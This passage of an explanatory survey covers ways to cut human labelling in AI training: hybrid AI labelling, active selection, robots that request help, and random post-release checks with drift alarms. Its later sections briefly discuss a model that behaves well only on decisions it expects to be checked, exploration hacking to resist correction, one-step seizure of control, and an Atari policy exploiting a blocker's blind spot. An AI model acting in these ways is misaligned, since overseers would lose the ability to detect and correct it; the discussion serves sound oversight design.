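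Liu and colleagues repeated the first stage of their system without human guidance. Both versions started with an average benchmark score of 71.0. After eight rounds, the version with human guidance reached 79.0 and the version without it reached 74.2. When the researchers also added rejected pairs to the training data with their labels reversed, the scores were 83.0 and 74.5. They did not compare their system with full human labelling.

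The human-guided score was still rising in the eighth round, from 77.2 to 79.0, so human labels were probably still useful when people stopped labelling. But the largest gains came in the second stage, after human labelling had ended. Evidently, a large set of careful human labels can support a great deal of automatic labelling on a fixed collection. The experiment does not show how long those labels would keep working for a policy that starts to produce new kinds of output.

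### When a model's agreement with itself rewards wrong answers

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied language models as they changed during training to solve maths problems. Each label was the correct answer to a problem. The labels came from an answer key, but in practice a developer might have to pay experts for them.

When a problem has no label, a developer can have the model answer it several times and reward the most common answer. This works if that answer is right. Suppose the correct answer is 15, but four of eight attempts give 12, three give 15 and one gives 9. Majority voting rewards 12, so the model becomes more likely to answer 12 and less likely to answer 15. This makes the next vote even more likely to be wrong.

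In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on majority answers helped at first and then caused performance to collapse. The majority answers had been getting less accurate before the collapse. When the researchers excluded the problems with wrong majority answers, training remained stable.

Not every wrong majority does the same damage. The training method subtracts the average reward for a problem from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. In the example, majority voting gives each attempt at 12 a signal of +1 and every other attempt −1. The correct label would give each attempt at 15 a signal of +1.29 and every other attempt −0.77. The corrective advantage gap (CAG) measures the distance between the two sets of signals:

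CAG = √(sum of squared differences between the two signals)

| Eight attempts at a problem | CAG |
|---|---|
| The majority answer is correct | 0 |
| Four share a wrong answer, three are correct, one has another wrong answer | 5.3 |
| Five share a wrong answer, three have other wrong answers | 2.8 |
| All eight share the same wrong answer | 0 |

In the last case every attempt gets the same reward, so training has no effect with or without the label. A label is most valuable when the most common answer is wrong but some attempts are correct, because training can then reinforce the correct attempts.

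A developer can calculate the CAG only after buying the label. Wang and colleagues therefore built CARE, which predicts it with two small neural networks. CARE uses the spread of answers, their lengths and the model's internal activity. For each batch of 64 problems, it works as follows with the two larger models:

1. The first network estimates the probability that each majority answer is correct. The 16 problems with the highest probabilities keep their majority answers, with less weight where the probability is lower.
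2. The second network predicts the CAG of the others. CARE buys labels for the 13 or so with the highest predictions.
3. CARE drops the remaining 35 problems.
4. The policy trains on the first two groups, and both networks train on the new labels.

More than half of the problems therefore get no label of any kind. The table shows average scores on six maths benchmarks. Both versions with 20% of labels had the same budget.

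| Model size (parameters) | No labels | 20%, chosen at random | 20%, chosen by CARE | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| 4 billion | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| 8 billion | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

CARE achieved 55% to 88% of the improvement that full labelling would have brought over no labels. In tests of the smallest model with other labelling budgets, CARE matched full labelling using 40% of the labels and did slightly better than it using 80%.

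As with RLTHF, the random version kept all the remaining AI labels, including the wrong ones. It did better when Wang and colleagues trained only on the problems people had labelled. They also tested a rule that was given every CAG in advance but kept the remaining majority answers, and it scored lower than CARE on all three models. Discarding doubtful AI labels can therefore matter as much as choosing which problems people should label.

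The share of labels that were purchased stayed at 20% throughout training. As the model improves, labels become useful on different maths problems, even though the correct answers stay the same. CARE's networks need new labels to follow that change, so a lower labelling rate could also make its choices worse.

### Does active selection beat random choice?

Choosing preference pairs for a reward model is a different problem from finding wrong AI labels, because an unchosen pair simply has no label. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that common selection rules spend labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. Their rule chooses the pair with the largest value of

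(margin of error) − |estimated score difference|

| Pair | Estimated difference | Margin of error | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A rule based only on large margins of error would select A, although its winner is already known, and one based on near-ties would select C. The new rule selects B, whose winner is the least certain.

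In a simple case, there are d unrelated pairs, one of which has a small true difference of ε. The rule based on margins of error then needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while the new rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a difference of 0.1, the first rule needs 10,000 labels and the new rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

On Anthropic's chat comparisons, the new rule produced more accurate reward models than random choice and four other methods, averaged over 50 runs. Its reward models were also better at picking the best of eight answers, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. Choosing near-ties improved accuracy slowly at first but caught up later. On artificial data, choosing near-ties did worst because it kept selecting from a group of similar, difficult pairs.

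These tests trained only the final layer of the reward model, on a fixed set of pairs. The theory also assumes that one linear formula explains everyone's choices.

By contrast, Oh and colleagues found that active selection gave almost no gain over random choice when they trained policies by online DPO. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it made no significant difference under one AI judge and did worse than random choice under two others. They suggest that a capable policy's own answers are already varied and relevant, so it learns well from random pairs. Asghari and colleagues did gain from active selection, but they used a different selection rule.

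Active selection therefore does not reliably beat random choice for preference data. It is more likely to do so when many pairs in the pool would barely improve the reward model, and when the selection rule accounts for what the model already predicts well. A developer should at least test random choice with the same budget before adopting a more complex rule.

### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

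All three hybrid systems can accept a wrong AI label. Suppose the AI labeller always prefers summaries that copy their source, even when they miss the main point. A reward model trained on its labels will learn the same preference, so the wrong labels will have large positive gaps. RLTHF will then treat them as some of its most reliable labels and never show them to people. Ensembles have the same weakness if all their members make the same mistake.

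Uncertainty was also a poor guide to mistakes in the maths experiments. Requesting labels for the problems with the most varied answers gave average scores of 22.5%, 31.5% and 36.9% on the three models, about the same as choosing problems at random. CARE did better because its networks learned from the labels which majority answers tended to be wrong. But it requests labels only for problems where its first network rates the majority answer as unreliable, so it gets no direct evidence about whether the majority answers it accepts are correct.

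The problem is worse if people make the same mistake, because asking them would not correct it. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers approved of heavy copying, for example. Xu and colleagues also warn that the pairs their method sends to people, which are the ones that are hard for AI, are mixed with pairs that people labelled wrongly. They reversed human labels that a reward model contradicted, which may have removed some genuine disagreements along with the mistakes.

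Liu and colleagues compared several ways of labelling with their human-verified labels. AI models guided by human examples matched those labels on 93% of objective questions and 84% of subjective ones, while people working without AI tools matched them on only 81% and 76%. The original annotators had used AI tools, which may have helped them avoid mistakes but may also have introduced mistakes that the AI labellers then repeated. Agreement rates cannot separate these two effects, and none of the three experiments measured how often people and the AI were both wrong on the same question.

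One response is to have people label a random sample of the outputs the system trusts. Suppose 5% of the trusted labels are wrong. A random sample of 400 would contain about 20 of these mistakes, whereas a rule that selects only uncertain outputs would find none. Labelling the sample corrects very few mistakes directly, but it lets people estimate how common they are and provides examples for improving the AI labeller's instructions. In CARE, it would also give the first network some human labels for the problems it trusts.

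Liu and colleagues ran this kind of check on their second stage. People agreed with 86% of the labels the system had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. With two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%. The remaining 14% of kept labels are not all mistakes, since people also disagree with one another.

RLTHF includes a smaller check, in which people look at a sample of the most trusted AI labels before the first round. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data. This check can reveal that the AI has badly misunderstood the task, but it is likely to miss rarer mistakes. A single early check would also go out of date if the policy later learned to write outputs that the AI labeller overrates.

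People checking a random sample cannot catch AI mistakes that they would make themselves. If they would make the same mistake as the AI in 12 of the 20 cases, they would report only eight, and the developer would estimate an error rate of 2% instead of 5%. More careful judgement can help. In one round of Liu and colleagues' system, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two replies raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points, while labels from people who also had written guidance, search engines and AI tools raised it by 3.2.

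That much care is more practical for a few hundred outputs than for a whole training set. The extra help should also be as independent of the AI labeller as possible. Running a program or checking a fact against its source can expose a mistake that the labeller and a second AI model would both make.

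## Robots that ask for help within a budget

When a robot cannot do its task, people can usually see the failure, such as a dropped mug or a jammed gear. Developers can therefore have people step in only when the robot needs help, so human work falls as the robot improves. In these systems, a label is the action a person takes, or would take, in the robot's place.

### Labels on the policy's own mistakes

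Many robots learn by imitating recordings of an expert. The expert rarely makes mistakes, so the recordings show little about how to recover from one. In the video game Super Mario Bros., for example, an expert program always jumped over obstacles from a distance. A policy that copied it often ended up right against an obstacle and got stuck, because the recordings contained no examples of what to do there.

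Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, address this problem with DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert performs the task, and a policy trains on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The policy performs the task itself.
3. The expert gives the right action for every situation the policy reached.
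4. A new policy trains on all the data so far. The process then returns to step 2.

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and a policy picks the wrong action in a share ε of the situations the expert reached. If the policy only copies the expert's recordings, its mistakes can raise the total penalty by as much as T²ε, because each mistake can lead to others. With DAgger, the increase is at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is now the error rate in the situations that the policies themselves reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

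If ε is 0.1%, u is 1 and the task has T = 100 steps, the limits are 10 for copying and 0.1 for DAgger, ignoring the constant. For 200 steps, they are 40 and 0.2. But if even the expert cannot repair a mistake, such as knocking a cup off the table, u can be as large as T and DAgger's advantage disappears.

DAgger's guarantee assumes that the expert labels every step in every round. By the paper's more favourable estimate, the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the task's length, T, so a task twice as long needs about four times as many labels. DAgger can let the expert control some of the steps in early rounds. The expert's share of control must fall towards zero, but the labelling rate does not fall, because the expert still labels the steps that the policy controls.

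In a racing game, a human expert labelled about 1,000 situations in each of 20 rounds. The policy almost never drove off the track after five rounds, and never after 15. Three quarters of the labels therefore came after the policy had almost stopped driving off the track.

### Turning a budget into a threshold

A person who supervises several robots cannot label every step. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the developer choose a budget α, the share of steps at which the robot should request help. The robot hands over control when a situation is either

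- novel, meaning that five versions of the policy, trained on different samples of the data, choose very different actions, or
- risky, meaning that the robot has a low estimated chance of finishing the task from there.

Novelty alone would miss steps that are familiar but delicate, such as threading a ring over a peg.

After each episode, the algorithm sets both thresholds from the situations the robot has visited. With a budget of 1%, it sets the risk threshold at the level that only 1% of those situations exceed, and it sets the novelty threshold the same way.

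Suppose the robot has visited 10,000 situations. Early in training, 100 of them have a risk above 0.8, so the threshold is 0.8. As the policy improves, the estimated risks fall until only 100 are above 0.3, and the threshold drops to 0.3. A situation with a risk of 0.5 would not have triggered a request before, but now it does. If the threshold had stayed at 0.8, the robot would have almost stopped asking for help.

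The budget thus keeps the rate of requests roughly constant, and the robot asks about smaller and smaller problems. To reduce the rate, the developer has to lower α. Hoque and colleagues suggest doing so at night, when fewer people are available, or once a trained robot is in use.

A budget can also reduce help too early. Suppose the robot moves to a new room, where 200 of the next 1,000 situations have a risk above 0.3. Requests rise at first. But 300 of the 11,000 situations on record now exceed the threshold and the budget allows only 110, so the threshold goes up. The robot then asks less often, even if retraining has not yet solved the problem.

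### What a limit on requests leaves out

Hoque and colleagues tested a 1% budget on a simulated robot that had to put a ring over a peg. Novelty triggered requests at a rate of 1.15% and risk at 0.79%. Each rate was close to the budget, but their total was nearly double it.

The experiment compared ThriftyDAgger with four other methods, all of which started with the same 2,687 human actions. The table shows how many additional human actions each method used and how often its final policy succeeded without help in 100 attempts.

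| Method | When the person helps | Further human actions | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Only before training | 1,317 | 24% |
| SafeDAgger | When the robot's action would probably differ from the person's | 1,540 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | As in SafeDAgger, but for longer at a time | 996 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | When the person decides to | 1,705 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | When the situation is novel or risky | 4,153 | 73% |

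LazyDAgger succeeded twice as often as behaviour cloning while using fewer additional human actions, so help during training can be more useful than extra examples beforehand. But SafeDAgger did no better than behaviour cloning, which suggests that badly timed requests for help can remove this advantage.

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person 84 times during training, compared with 124 under HG-DAgger, but the person took about 2,450 more actions, or 42% of the total instead of 17%. This can happen because the budget limits how often the robot asks for help, but not how long the person then stays in control. ThriftyDAgger therefore saves the person time only if each interruption takes longer than about 61 actions.

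In a study of how well people could work with these methods, ten participants each supervised three simulated robots. The participants played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed help, except under HG-DAgger, which required them to watch the robots constantly. The table shows averages per participant.

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Tasks completed by the robots | Card pairs found |
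|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, participants did less work and the robots completed more tasks. But each session lasted only 350 steps, so the study does not show how the need for help changes as robots keep learning.

### Robots that retrain on the job

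Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, measured that change with Sirius, a system in which a person watches a robot work and takes over when it seems about to fail. The robot then retrains on the recordings. Human corrections get half of the training weight, and the 15 robot actions before each correction get none, because they probably led to the problem.

Over three rounds, the share of steps under human control fell on two simulated and two real tasks, including inserting gears and packing coffee pods. Liu and colleagues report more detail for only one task, on which the operator took over less often and for less time. They had only one operator per task and did not count the time the operator spent watching, which did not fall.

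A round ended when the number of human-controlled steps reached a third of the number in the initial demonstrations. If that third is 1,000 steps, a round lasts 5,000 steps when the person controls 20% of them and 20,000 when the person controls 5%. Each retraining therefore gets the same number of new labels, while the labelling rate falls as the robot needs less help. Liu and colleagues chose this rule to make their comparison fair, and mention retraining after a fixed time or number of tasks as alternatives.

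They also tested which runs to keep when storage is limited. On two simulated tasks, they kept only 500 runs, which was 15% of the total on one task and 30% on the other. Discarding the runs with the least human help worked as well as keeping everything, or better. Discarding the oldest runs, as Christiano and colleagues did with old labels in the Atari games, worked less well. Old corrections can evidently stay useful for longer than recent runs in which nothing went wrong.

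*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents Sirius-Fleet, a system that reduces how much people need to watch the robots. People watch all the time only in the first round. After that, the system predicts what the robot's cameras will show next and alerts a person if the prediction resembles earlier failures or is unfamiliar.

Sirius-Fleet adjusts its threshold for unfamiliar situations in the opposite direction to ThriftyDAgger. It raises the threshold on tasks where people rarely intervene, so requests for help can fall as the robot improves. They may not fall to zero, because the threshold never goes above roughly the 95th percentile of past situations. Over three rounds, people intervened less, and the robots' success without help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on real robots. Robots and people together succeeded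 more than 95% of the time.

### When the surroundings change

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares a robot's progress with recorded demonstrations and requests help when the two differ too much. The system adjusts its threshold after missed failures and false alarms. Over three rounds on four real tasks, the share of human control fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. However, ARMADA had more room to improve because it started with a higher share. When a robot fails, ARMADA moves it back to an earlier position while a person restores the scene, which takes extra human work at first.

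To test how a policy handles new surroundings, Yu and colleagues had three robots fold towels in three scenes with different distracting objects. After each of three 20-minute sessions, they retrained the policy and tested it in an unseen fourth scene. Its success rate rose steadily, and by more than it did with one robot in one scene. The three robots also collected more than twice as many human corrections, so the larger gain could come from the variety, the extra data, or both.

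For an entirely new task, ARMADA needs new demonstrations before it can detect failures. Some robots still misjudged how a mug was turned or how deep their grip was after retraining, and Yu and colleagues think that corrections alone cannot fix such perception errors.

### How often robots needed help in 2026

*Recova* (2026) reports one of the steepest declines in human help. A robot learning to draw a mahjong tile needed a human takeover in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. But seven episodes is a small sample, and a robot that still needed help in 35% of episodes would go seven in a row without it about one time in 20. In a later session with four robot stations, the policy completed 22 of 31 episodes, and people controlled the robots 11% of the time.

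A low share of human control can also reflect easier work. *Mulligan* (2026) gives a robot more practice in situations where it performs badly. Robots and operators together completed 98% of 1,009 episodes, and the share of human control generally fell. The share was similar when situations were chosen in the ordinary way, but the two resulting policies had different success rates in separate tests. Developers therefore cannot judge a policy only by how often it asks for help, and the same policy may need more help with harder work.

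A robot can sometimes ask a person a question instead of having them take over. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes a robot that asks what the person wants if the instruction is unclear, and requests physical help only if it cannot find a suitable action. In a block-insertion task, people intervened in 5% of the steps, compared with 6% when they decided for themselves when to intervene and 26% when disagreement between several policies triggered the request. In simulation, the figures were 6%, 20% and 27% respectively. Each question counted as only one step, so the comparison may understate the effort of answering.

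Human corrections are not always right. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots during training. Judged against fully trained policies, their actions were better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. If mistakes are this common, a robot that seldom asks for help has few correct examples to outweigh the wrong ones.

The kind of help people give can also change. *RaC* (2025) divides help into recovery, which returns the robot to a familiar situation, and correction, which completes the step. With ordinary interventions, the share of recovery fell sharply in later rounds. Its method requires people to do both, which keeps examples of recovery in the data.

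### Handing over to a classifier

The robots described so far can call a person back at any time. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested what happens if the person leaves for good. A person watched a policy learn an Atari game and blocked every action that would cause a "catastrophe", an outcome the researchers had forbidden. The researchers then trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over the blocking.

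| Game | Catastrophe | Human time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving close to the bottom of the screen | 4 hours | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own barriers | 4.5 hours | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 4.5 hours, plus 20 minutes correcting labels | 1 death per 10,000 frames, compared with 50 without blocking |

In Space Invaders, after the person blocked the policy from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely went near the others. The researchers therefore started some episodes in the middle or on the right. Without this change, Space Invaders would have taken about 70 hours.

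In Road Runner, a policy can earn more points by dying and repeating the first level than by moving on. An early version of the classifier prevented this at first, but after 16 million frames the policy had learned to wait in the top right corner for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The classifier did not detect this danger, and the death rate rose almost to the level without blocking.

Saunders and colleagues then looked through the 20,000 training frames for wrong labels. Correcting them took 20 minutes and cut the average death rate to a twentieth of what it had been. Old labelling mistakes were therefore part of the problem, along with the change in the policy.

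Blocking also had to continue after the policy had mastered a game. In Pong, the policy still attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 episodes. The rate fell when the researchers stopped training the policy, which suggests that continued training made it forget what to avoid.

To estimate the human time for other tasks, they used this formula:

time = seconds per label × situations watched per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

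For Pong, this gives 0.8 × 166 × 120, or about 16,000 seconds, a little over four hours. Once the policy had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once in every 100,000 situations. Collecting 120 examples from this policy would take about 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, a policy might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and a person would need at least a year to watch them all.

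Early labelling therefore takes much less human effort for mistakes that a policy makes from the start, but it gives no examples of dangers the policy meets only later. Saunders and colleagues suggest calling the person back when the policy nears unfamiliar situations, which works only if the system notices every new danger. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), an automated agent learns alongside the robot's policy and decides when and how to intervene, but a person can still take over.

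### A rate set by a clock or by need

The 2017 Atari experiments reduced labelling according to how long training had run. Help on request can respond to a sudden change immediately, and people don't have to watch a robot do routine work. But none of these robot experiments compared help on request with the same amount of help given at fixed intervals.

Requests also fall more slowly than failures if the detector raises false alarms. On a mug-hanging task, ARMADA's detector caught 78% of failures and raised a false alarm in about 18% of successful attempts. The table applies these rates to a robot that makes 1,000 attempts a day.

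| Share of attempts that would fail | Correct requests | False alarms | Total requests | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39 | 167 | 206 | 11 |
| 1% | 8 | 174 | 181 | 2 |

Failures fall by four fifths, but requests fall by only 12%. The detector did better on other tasks, with an average accuracy of nearly 95%, but any steady rate of false alarms sets a minimum amount of human work. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more failures.

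A fixed schedule makes staffing easier, because the developer can plan how many people to have available each week. But robots' requests for help can arrive all at once. ARMADA queues them, and a robot has to wait if every operator is busy. Robots running the same policy may well run into trouble together when their surroundings change, so the queue would be longest when the robots most need help.

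Asking for help on a schedule also doesn't depend on the robot's estimate of its own performance. In Road Runner, the classifier predicted no danger in the top right corner, so a system that asked for help only when the classifier was unsure might never have asked. A person who watched a few minutes of play each day would probably have noticed the deaths. Robots have an advantage because a person or a sensor can often tell afterwards whether the task succeeded. A language model's wrong answer may look as good as a right one, so a request based on need is harder to trigger.

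## Checking a random share of decisions indefinitely

A person who looks at a few random decisions every day can find mistakes that neither the model nor a failure detector would flag. These checks can continue after release, and each one can provide a new training label. The labelling rate then falls to a minimum above zero, which the developer has to choose.

### Training that continues after release

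Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) gives the basic argument for continued checking. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than retraining takes. The developer then doesn't have to anticipate every difficult decision. When the inputs change, the model may behave badly for a while, but training on the new decisions corrects it.

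Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do, and let k be the number of decisions the model makes before training can take account of a given one. Over T decisions, Christiano's goal is to lose no more than about

ρ × k × √T

compared with an aligned model, meaning one that does what people want. If ρ is $1 and k is 100, this comes to $100,000 over a million decisions, or 10 cents each. Over 100 million decisions it is $1 million, or one cent each. The average loss per decision keeps shrinking because the model keeps learning.

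Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute apply the idea in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The system here is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. Two AI systems debate whether an answer or action is right, and a model that imitates human judges picks the winner. The debates continue after release, and the developer retrains the agent on the results every k steps.

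Christiano's model trains on decisions as they arise, and in the debate sketch every action gets a debate, so neither proposal limits the checks to a random share. People can't judge every decision of a widely used system, which makes a random share the practical version. If people check a share p of decisions and each checked decision counts 1/p times in training, the training signal stays correct on average but becomes noisier. In the simplest theory, the bound on the total loss then grows by a factor of √(1/p), which is tenfold if people check 1%.

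### How checks limit the harm

The argument has four premises:

- No single decision can cause a catastrophe.
- The checked decisions are a random sample.
- The judgement of each checked decision is sound.
- Training corrects errors soon after a check reveals them.

Suppose the model develops a new fault, and people check each decision with probability p. The fault will occur 1/p times on average by the time someone first catches it. If p is 1%, that average is 100, but in one case out of 20 the fault will occur about 300 times or more. A rarer fault takes longer to catch, but the expected number of occurrences is the same.

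The fault also continues until a corrected model is in use. If it affects a share f of decisions, the expected harm is at most

ρ × (1/p + f × k)

With p = 1%, f = 1 in 1,000 and k = 100,000, the fault occurs about 200 times, half of them during the retraining delay after the first catch. Checking ten times as many decisions would reduce the total to 110. Halving the delay would reduce it to 150 without any extra checks. But one example may not be enough to correct the fault. If training needs 20, the fault will occur about 2,000 times before people find that many.

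Halving p, the share of decisions checked, doubles the harm that each new fault does before anyone sees it, however good the model has become. In Ibarz and colleagues' Atari runs, a new bad habit would have occurred about 40 times before anyone saw it if it appeared at the start, and about 400 times if it appeared at the end, when people saw much less of the policy's behaviour.

A lower share can still make sense if new faults become rare. Let v be the number of new faults a year, c the cost of a check and N the number of decisions a year. The harm before detection plus the cost of checking is then vρ/p + cpN, which is lowest when

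p = √(vρ / cN)

The best share of decisions to check is 1% if there are ten new faults a year, each occurrence does $100 of harm, each check costs $1 and there are 10 million decisions. If new faults appear a quarter as often, the best share falls only to 0.5%, and it reaches zero only if new faults stop.

### Decisions that nobody can undo

The argument fails if an AI system could seize control or corrupt its own training in one step. Christiano accepts this and treats catastrophes as a separate problem, which he expects to be easier to work on once the low-stakes problem is solved.

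Buhl and colleagues instead try to design a setting where the stakes really are low. Their agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a report resembling a research paper. Developers use the report only if it passes repeated debates, and they reset the datacentre after each run. With these limits, sabotage should require many bad actions. If a run has 10,000 actions and the error rate is 0.1%, the agent makes about ten errors, which is harmless if sabotage needs at least 30.

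However, an average can hide a dangerous run. An agent that makes 1,000 errors in one run out of 100 and none in the others averages the same number of errors as an agent that makes ten in every run. Checking a random 1% of the actions in the bad run would reveal about ten errors, which would help if people saw the results before they used the report.

Buhl and colleagues concede that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be low-stakes. For such systems they suggest, among other things, judging candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out. Developers of ordinary products can lower ρ more simply, by setting spending limits or requiring a person to approve anything irreversible.

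### Checks that the model can predict

A model that could tell which decisions people would check might behave well only on those. Drawing the sample after the model has acted, using random numbers it can't access, prevents this. Training then gives the model the same incentive to behave well on every decision, because any of them might be checked.

Reviewers can also bias the sample without meaning to, for example by skipping long or confusing cases. If they skip 10% of the sample and find failures in 1% of the rest, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%. A developer should record every skipped case and have someone else review it if possible.

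### Judges who make the same mistake every time

Continued training pushes the model towards whatever the judges approve of. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of days. AI could still cause great trouble there, because things could get worse in a thousand small steps that people don't understand.

Buhl and colleagues add a term for this to the loss:

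ρ × k × √T + ρ × e × T

where e is the share of decisions on which the model makes mistakes even after successful training. Suppose k is 10 and e is 1%. The two terms are equal after a million decisions, at 10,000ρ each. After 100 million, the second is ten times as large as the first. More checks by the same judges would not reduce it.

Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, so the main concern is systematic mistakes, like the 2019 labellers' approval of copied summaries. Debate is meant to expose such mistakes, since each AI system gains by pointing out flaws in the other's case. In experiments, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but so far it has not helped when the debaters had no such advantage. A debater may also win with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find.

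### Errors that training doesn't fix

The √T bound holds for convex losses, which have no false low points where training can get stuck. Neural networks don't meet this condition. Christiano replies that the comparison should be with the best model that training can find, and that the experiments he knew of broadly fitted the theory. He adds that he would change his mind if new evidence contradicted it.

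A capable model might also resist correction by never trying a behaviour that training would reward. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and describe the lack of a reliable way to rule it out as a major gap. They do not think current techniques can support a strong safety case of this kind.

Even ordinary errors can persist. Emojis became more common in Meta's chat model although they earned no reward. Random checks show whether an attempt to repair such a fault has worked, though they can't repair it themselves. If the fault is just as common in the sample after retraining, the developer can withdraw the model or return to an earlier version.

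### How many checks it takes

If a fraction f of decisions are failures, the chance of seeing at least one in n random checks is 1 − (1 − f)^n. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 decisions, this chance reaches 95% at 2,995 checks. A failure ten times rarer takes ten times as many. If reviewers recognise only half of the failures they look at, the number of checks needed doubles.

Measuring a gradual decline is a different problem. Suppose that a reward model used to agree with people on 75% of pairs, and the developer wants to know whether agreement has fallen to 70%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the usual formula for a two-sided test gives

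n = (1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.70 × 0.30))² / 0.05²

or about 610 labels. A fall of 10 points would take only about 160, and a fall of 2.5 points about 2,400. These figures treat the original 75% as exact. If the developer has to estimate it as well, detecting the 5-point fall takes about 1,250 labels before and 1,250 after.

The formula also assumes that the developer looks at the result once, after all 610 labels have arrived. A developer who looks every day and stops at the first bad result will raise far too many false alarms, because each look is another chance for random variation to produce a bad result.

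### An alarm that allows for repeated looks

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, provide a test that stays valid however often the developer looks. It works as follows:

1. From a set of labelled examples collected before release, calculate an upper limit on the model's original error rate.
2. Choose how large an increase to tolerate, such as five percentage points.
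3. As new labels arrive, keep updating a lower limit on the current error rate. This limit is cautious enough to hold at all times at once, with a chosen probability.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerated increase.

If the error rate never rises by more than the tolerated amount, the chance that the test ever raises an alarm stays below a level the developer sets in advance. The test still works when labels arrive late or in batches. It is also insensitive to harmless changes, which avoids needless retraining. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas gave a network distorted images of handwritten digits. Only consistently moving the digits did enough harm to raise the alarm, although this looked like the mildest distortion to a person.

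When conditions keep changing, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. Suppose a reward model disagrees with people on 25% of the first 10,000 checked pairs and on 35% after that. The average passes 30% only after another 10,000 checks. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising the alarm when any of the tests does. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another method, which on average detects larger rises in the error rate sooner.

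An alarm of this kind can control the labelling rate. In normal operation, people label a small random share of outputs, as OpenAI did for validation in 2019. After an alarm, the developer buys more labels, especially on outputs like the ones that failed, and retrains the reward model. It then measures a new baseline on fresh random outputs and returns to the lower rate. The developer should use each label in the test before training the reward model on it, since accuracy on training examples would overstate accuracy on new ones.

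An alarm may go off because the outputs have become harder to tell apart, as Stiennon and colleagues' later summaries did, and not because the reward model has become worse. To check for this, a developer can have two people label some of the same pairs. If their agreement with each other falls as much as the reward model's agreement with them, more labels may not help much.

### Combining many AI judgements with a few human ones

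An AI judge can review every decision cheaply, but its errors may all lean the same way. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a way to correct for this with a small random sample of human labels:

estimate = AI's average on all decisions + average of (human − AI) on the checked ones

Suppose an AI judge reports failures in 4% of 100,000 decisions. People check a random 1,000 of the 100,000 and find failures in 6%, where the AI judge had reported 4.5%. The AI judge therefore underreported the failure rate by 1.5 percentage points in the sample, and adding this to the original 4% gives a corrected estimate of 5.5%. Estimates corrected this way are right on average even if the AI judge is badly biased.

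Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that when AI scores are plentiful, the share of human labels this saves is about r², where r is the correlation between the human and AI scores. A correlation of 0.63 saves 40%, which reduces the 610 labels needed to detect a 5-point fall to about 370. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning such samples, which reduce to the ordinary formulas if the AI's predictions carry no information.

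Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the method on six sets of machine translations with human scores. The 95% confidence intervals based on one AI judge's scores alone contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those based on human scores alone.

Saving human labels is harder when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of decisions are failures and the AI judge catches 80% of them. The judge saves about 35% of the human labels if it wrongly flags 1% of the good decisions, but only about 10% if it wrongly flags 5%.

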